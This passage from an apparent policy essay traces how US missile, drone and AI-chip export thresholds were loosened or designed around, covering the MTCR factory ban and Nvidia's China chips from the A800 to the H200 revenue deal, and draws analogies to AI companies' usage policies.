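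The reasons were again mainly commercial. A US official told Reuters that the country would become "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China" (quoted in Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). The change opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers. Al-Monitor (2025) named General Atomics, Kratos and Anduril among the manufacturers that would benefit. Anduril is OpenAI's partner in drone defence.

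These steps look like a slippery slope. In a September 2025 fact sheet, the State Department presented the new policy as building on both the 2020 change and Biden's memorandum. Each step was also technical enough to benefit from what Volokh calls small-change tolerance, since few voters have a view on whether a drone's speed should affect its export category. In February 2018, Van Diepen, an opponent, warned that relaxing the controls on drones could later help justify relaxing them for conventionally armed missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). Van Diepen meant a decision by the whole regime, which has not happened, but seven years later the United States alone loosened its policy on some missiles.

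That doesn't prove that the first step caused the later ones. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine greatly increased demand for drones and long-range missiles. The United States might have loosened its missile policy in 2025 even if it had left its drone policy unchanged.

### Why the ban on factories lasted longer

The ban on exporting factories survived all of this, at least on paper. Ford's 2020 policy kept it, and Van Diepen says the January 2025 memorandum reaffirmed it, calling it the regime's only absolute "thou shalt not". Officials who wanted to sell drones could say that the presumption against those sales had always allowed exceptions, but the ban on exporting factories allowed none.

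The White House's summary of the memorandum, however, may describe a slightly narrower ban than the Guidelines do. The summary rules out the transfer of "complete production facilities" with everything needed to make a Category I system "independently", but the Guidelines' ban has no such limit. A plant that builds and assembles a missile but imports its engines might be allowed under the summary and forbidden under the Guidelines. Van Diepen doesn't read the memorandum as narrowing the ban, and its unpublished text may rule out the narrower reading.

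The ban probably also lasted because exporters had little reason to oppose it. General Atomics makes money by selling Reapers, and a customer that can build its own stops buying them and may start competing. The ban protected American manufacturers' future sales, unlike the presumption, which lost them sales. The flat ban's better record is therefore only modest evidence that flat wording helps a rule last.

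The ban may soon come under more pressure, because the United States now wants its allies to make more weapons themselves. Karako objects that the ban stops the United States from helping Japan and Australia set up plants for Tomahawk cruise missiles or hypersonic weapons. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, mentions reforms to the MTCR as a way to increase allies' contributions, according to Payload, a space industry news outlet. If those reforms cover factories, a government could lift the ban openly by giving the "further notice" that the Guidelines mention. It would be harder for the government to argue that the old policy, properly understood, already allowed help with factories.

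### Does refusing to sell create competitors?

Supporters of flexible licensing say that strict denial defeated its own purpose. Karako argues that it encouraged Turkey, South Korea and Israel to develop their own drone and missile industries and let China into the market. When Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine was flying Turkish Bayraktar drones, which Karako attributes to the MTCR restrictions on American ones. Several US partners in the Middle East turned to China after Washington repeatedly refused to sell them drones, according to *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality* (Dent and Rumley, 2025). China has sold drones to Jordan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Iraq, and a Chinese company formed a joint venture with a Saudi one to make them in Saudi Arabia. By refusing to sell finished drones, the United States may have encouraged the kind of local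 production that the MTCR's founders most wanted to prevent.

Refusing a sale also means giving up some control over how the buyer uses the product. Under the 2020 policy, a country that bought an unarmed American drone could not arm it without US permission, and American officials could monitor its use. Karako says Chinese sales come without such restrictions.

How much this matters depends on whether the buyer can get something similar elsewhere. Suppose a government refuses to sell ten drones. If there is an 80% chance that the buyer will get ten comparable ones from another country, the refusal keeps two drones from the buyer on average and gives up any say over the other eight. If the chance is 10%, it keeps nine from the buyer. Ford's case was therefore stronger for slow surveillance drones, which many countries could make by 2020, than for advanced cruise missiles, and the policy kept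 the presumption of denial for those missiles.

The argument about competitors has weaknesses too. Turkey, Israel and South Korea all face serious military threats and might have built their own industries anyway. Van Diepen thinks the January 2025 memorandum will also create competitors, because it allows exports that support other countries' missile and drone programmes. Both arguments can be right, because selling a finished drone takes a customer away from a foreign rival, while selling components and know-how may create a new rival. Van Diepen adds that other governments can now use the same "national discretion" to supply their own friends that are hostile to the United States.

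Case-by-case licensing doesn't always lead to a sale. Kuramitsu notes that the United States armed Ukraine heavily but had not been selling or donating large drones to it, for fear that Russia would capture the technology. Dent and Rumley welcome the 2025 change but want strict conditions and robust oversight. When the change was announced, they saw no clear principles on which drones the United States would sell, or to whom.

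### Chips made to fit under the line

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) limited exports of AI chips to China on October 7, 2022. A chip needed a licence if it passed two thresholds. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and it had to have a processing score of at least 4,800. To get the score, BIS multiplied the number of operations the chip could perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it was working on. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

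$$312 \times 16 = 4{,}992.$$

The A100's links to other chips ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, which matched one threshold, and the chip was just over the other. BIS reviewed license applications for most Chinese buyers under a presumption of denial, which the MTCR also uses.

A chip needed a licence only if it passed both thresholds, so Nvidia had to lower just one figure. Within weeks it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with slower links. It followed with the H800, a similarly modified version of the much faster H100.

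| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | covered | covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | not covered | covered |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | covered | covered |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | not covered | covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | not covered | not covered |

Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But good engineers can arrange the work so that the chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

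BIS closed this gap on October 17, 2023. It dropped the link-speed test, so a score of 4,800 alone made a chip subject to the controls. It also covered some weaker chips with a lot of processing power per square millimetre, because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips to do the work of a large one. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, about 1.3% below the new threshold of 2,400 for chips of about its density.

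Nvidia broke no law by doing this. BIS cares about what Chinese laboratories and armed forces can do with AI, but it can only measure chip features that roughly indicate this. A designer can cut back the features the rule measures and keep others that customers value. Missile makers have done something similar. Russia advertises an export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms, just under both MTCR thresholds.

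An AI company could face the same problem with its customers. If it defined mass surveillance as any search covering more than 10,000 people, an agency could split one large search into several covering 9,900 people each.

Governments can supplement a numerical threshold with a test of purpose. Under the MTCR Guidelines, the presumption of denial also applies to a missile of any size if the exporting government judges that the buyer intends it for weapons of mass destruction. This makes the threshold harder to get around, but it again requires governments to judge intent and to have evidence about the buyer, which the threshold was meant to make unnecessary.

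### When the same number means something else

Even if nobody designs around a threshold, technical progress changes what it covers. In 2022 the A100 was only slightly above the threshold of 4,800. Nvidia's B200, announced in March 2024, scores about 36,000, so a chip at the threshold has about 13% of the B200's processing power. A threshold that at first covered only the most advanced chips will eventually cover ordinary ones too. BIS can then either keep restricting products that matter less each year or raise the threshold and look as if it is backing down.

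Large drones put the MTCR in the same position. Its threshold is 500 kilograms because a drone or missile that could carry that much might deliver a nuclear bomb, but by 2020 the threshold also covered slow surveillance aircraft that few people expected to carry one. Ford concluded that "fixed technological parameters" can spoil even wise standards over time. In cyber security, his department preferred to define irresponsible behaviour by its effects rather than the tools used, which amounts to choosing a standard.

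The United States also has separate export limits for smaller commercial drones. On August 14, 2026, it raised a flight-time threshold in these limits from 30 minutes to three hours and dropped a test of how well a drone handles gusts of wind. CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026) explains that hobbyists can now get technology that only specialised manufacturers once had. The same rule change tightened controls for certain countries, particularly those under sanctions or embargoes. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it was one of several measures meant to expand exports.

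A numerical threshold can also become too weak. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's processing power but faster memory, and the 2023 thresholds did not measure memory speed. When BIS wrote them, officials were mainly worried about the training of AI models. By 2025 developers were also using enormous amounts of computing power to run models that work through a problem at length before answering, which often depends more on memory speed than on processing power. The H20 had therefore become more useful to Chinese companies, although neither the chip nor the threshold had changed. In December 2024 BIS had restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, which a BIS fact sheet describes as "used in almost all AI data center chips". But those restrictions applied to memory sold separately, and the H20 came with its memory built in.

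Once people accept that a numerical limit should be raised, it may be hard to say where to stop. The United States had a separate agreement with South Korea that limited the range of South Korean missiles. Karako recounts that the limit was 180 kilometres in 1979, rose to 300 in 1997 and 800 in 2012, and ended in 2021. South Korea had a good argument each time, because North Korea's forces were growing. But the limits differed only in degree, in Schelling's terms, and 800 kilometres was no more natural a stopping place than 300, which at least matched the MTCR.

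### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. The requirement also covered other chips with similar memory or link speeds, two features that the 2023 thresholds had missed. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, largely on H20 chips it could no longer sell. The H20's specifications did not change, but in July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences, and in August President Trump confirmed that the company would pay the government 15% of its revenue from these sales.

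On December 8, 2025, Trump said the US would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the proceeds. The H200's processing score, which is the same as the H100's, is more than three times the export-control threshold of 4,800 and nearly seven times the H20's score. The deal did not include Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200.

BIS put the terms into a rule in January 2026. Chips above the 2023 thresholds still needed a licence, but BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for those with a score below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The seller had to show that American customers had enough supply, and could ship to China at most half as many of a given chip as it sold in the United States. The buyer had to have procedures to prevent misuse, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to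 test the chips before they went to China. The government would collect its 25% as an import tariff when the chips arrived for testing.

BIS apparently set the 2026 ceiling to fit chips already on sale. AMD's MI325X, a competitor of the H200, scores about 20,900. In 2022 and 2023, BIS set the limits first and Nvidia then designed chips to fit them.

The case for selling these chips resembles the one for selling drones. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95% to 50% in four years, and called the controls a failure. If Chinese developers can't buy from Nvidia, they have more reason to write software for chips made by Huawei, its main Chinese rival. Huawei also gets more money for research. Supporters of sales would rather keep those developers dependent on American technology that is one or two generations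 behind the best.

This argument was weaker for chips than for slow drones. Saudi Arabia could buy a fairly good substitute for a Reaper from China, but in 2025 no Chinese company could match Nvidia's best chips in both quality and quantity. Refusing to export chips was therefore more likely to leave the buyer without an equivalent. Selling chips to China also may not keep it dependent on American suppliers. China had been trying to make its own chips since long before 2022, and after the United States allowed sales of the H20 again, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it.

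Under the revenue deals, the government that judges whether a chip sale is safe now earns more if it approves the sale. When the State Department turned down a drone sale, the manufacturer lost money, but the officials deciding did not depend on the sale for revenue. If Nvidia applies to sell $10 billion worth of H200s, a refusal also costs the government $2.5 billion. BIS can still refuse, and a more powerful chip would still face the presumption of denial. An AI company has a similar financial incentive to approve when it decides whether a general's request fits its policy.
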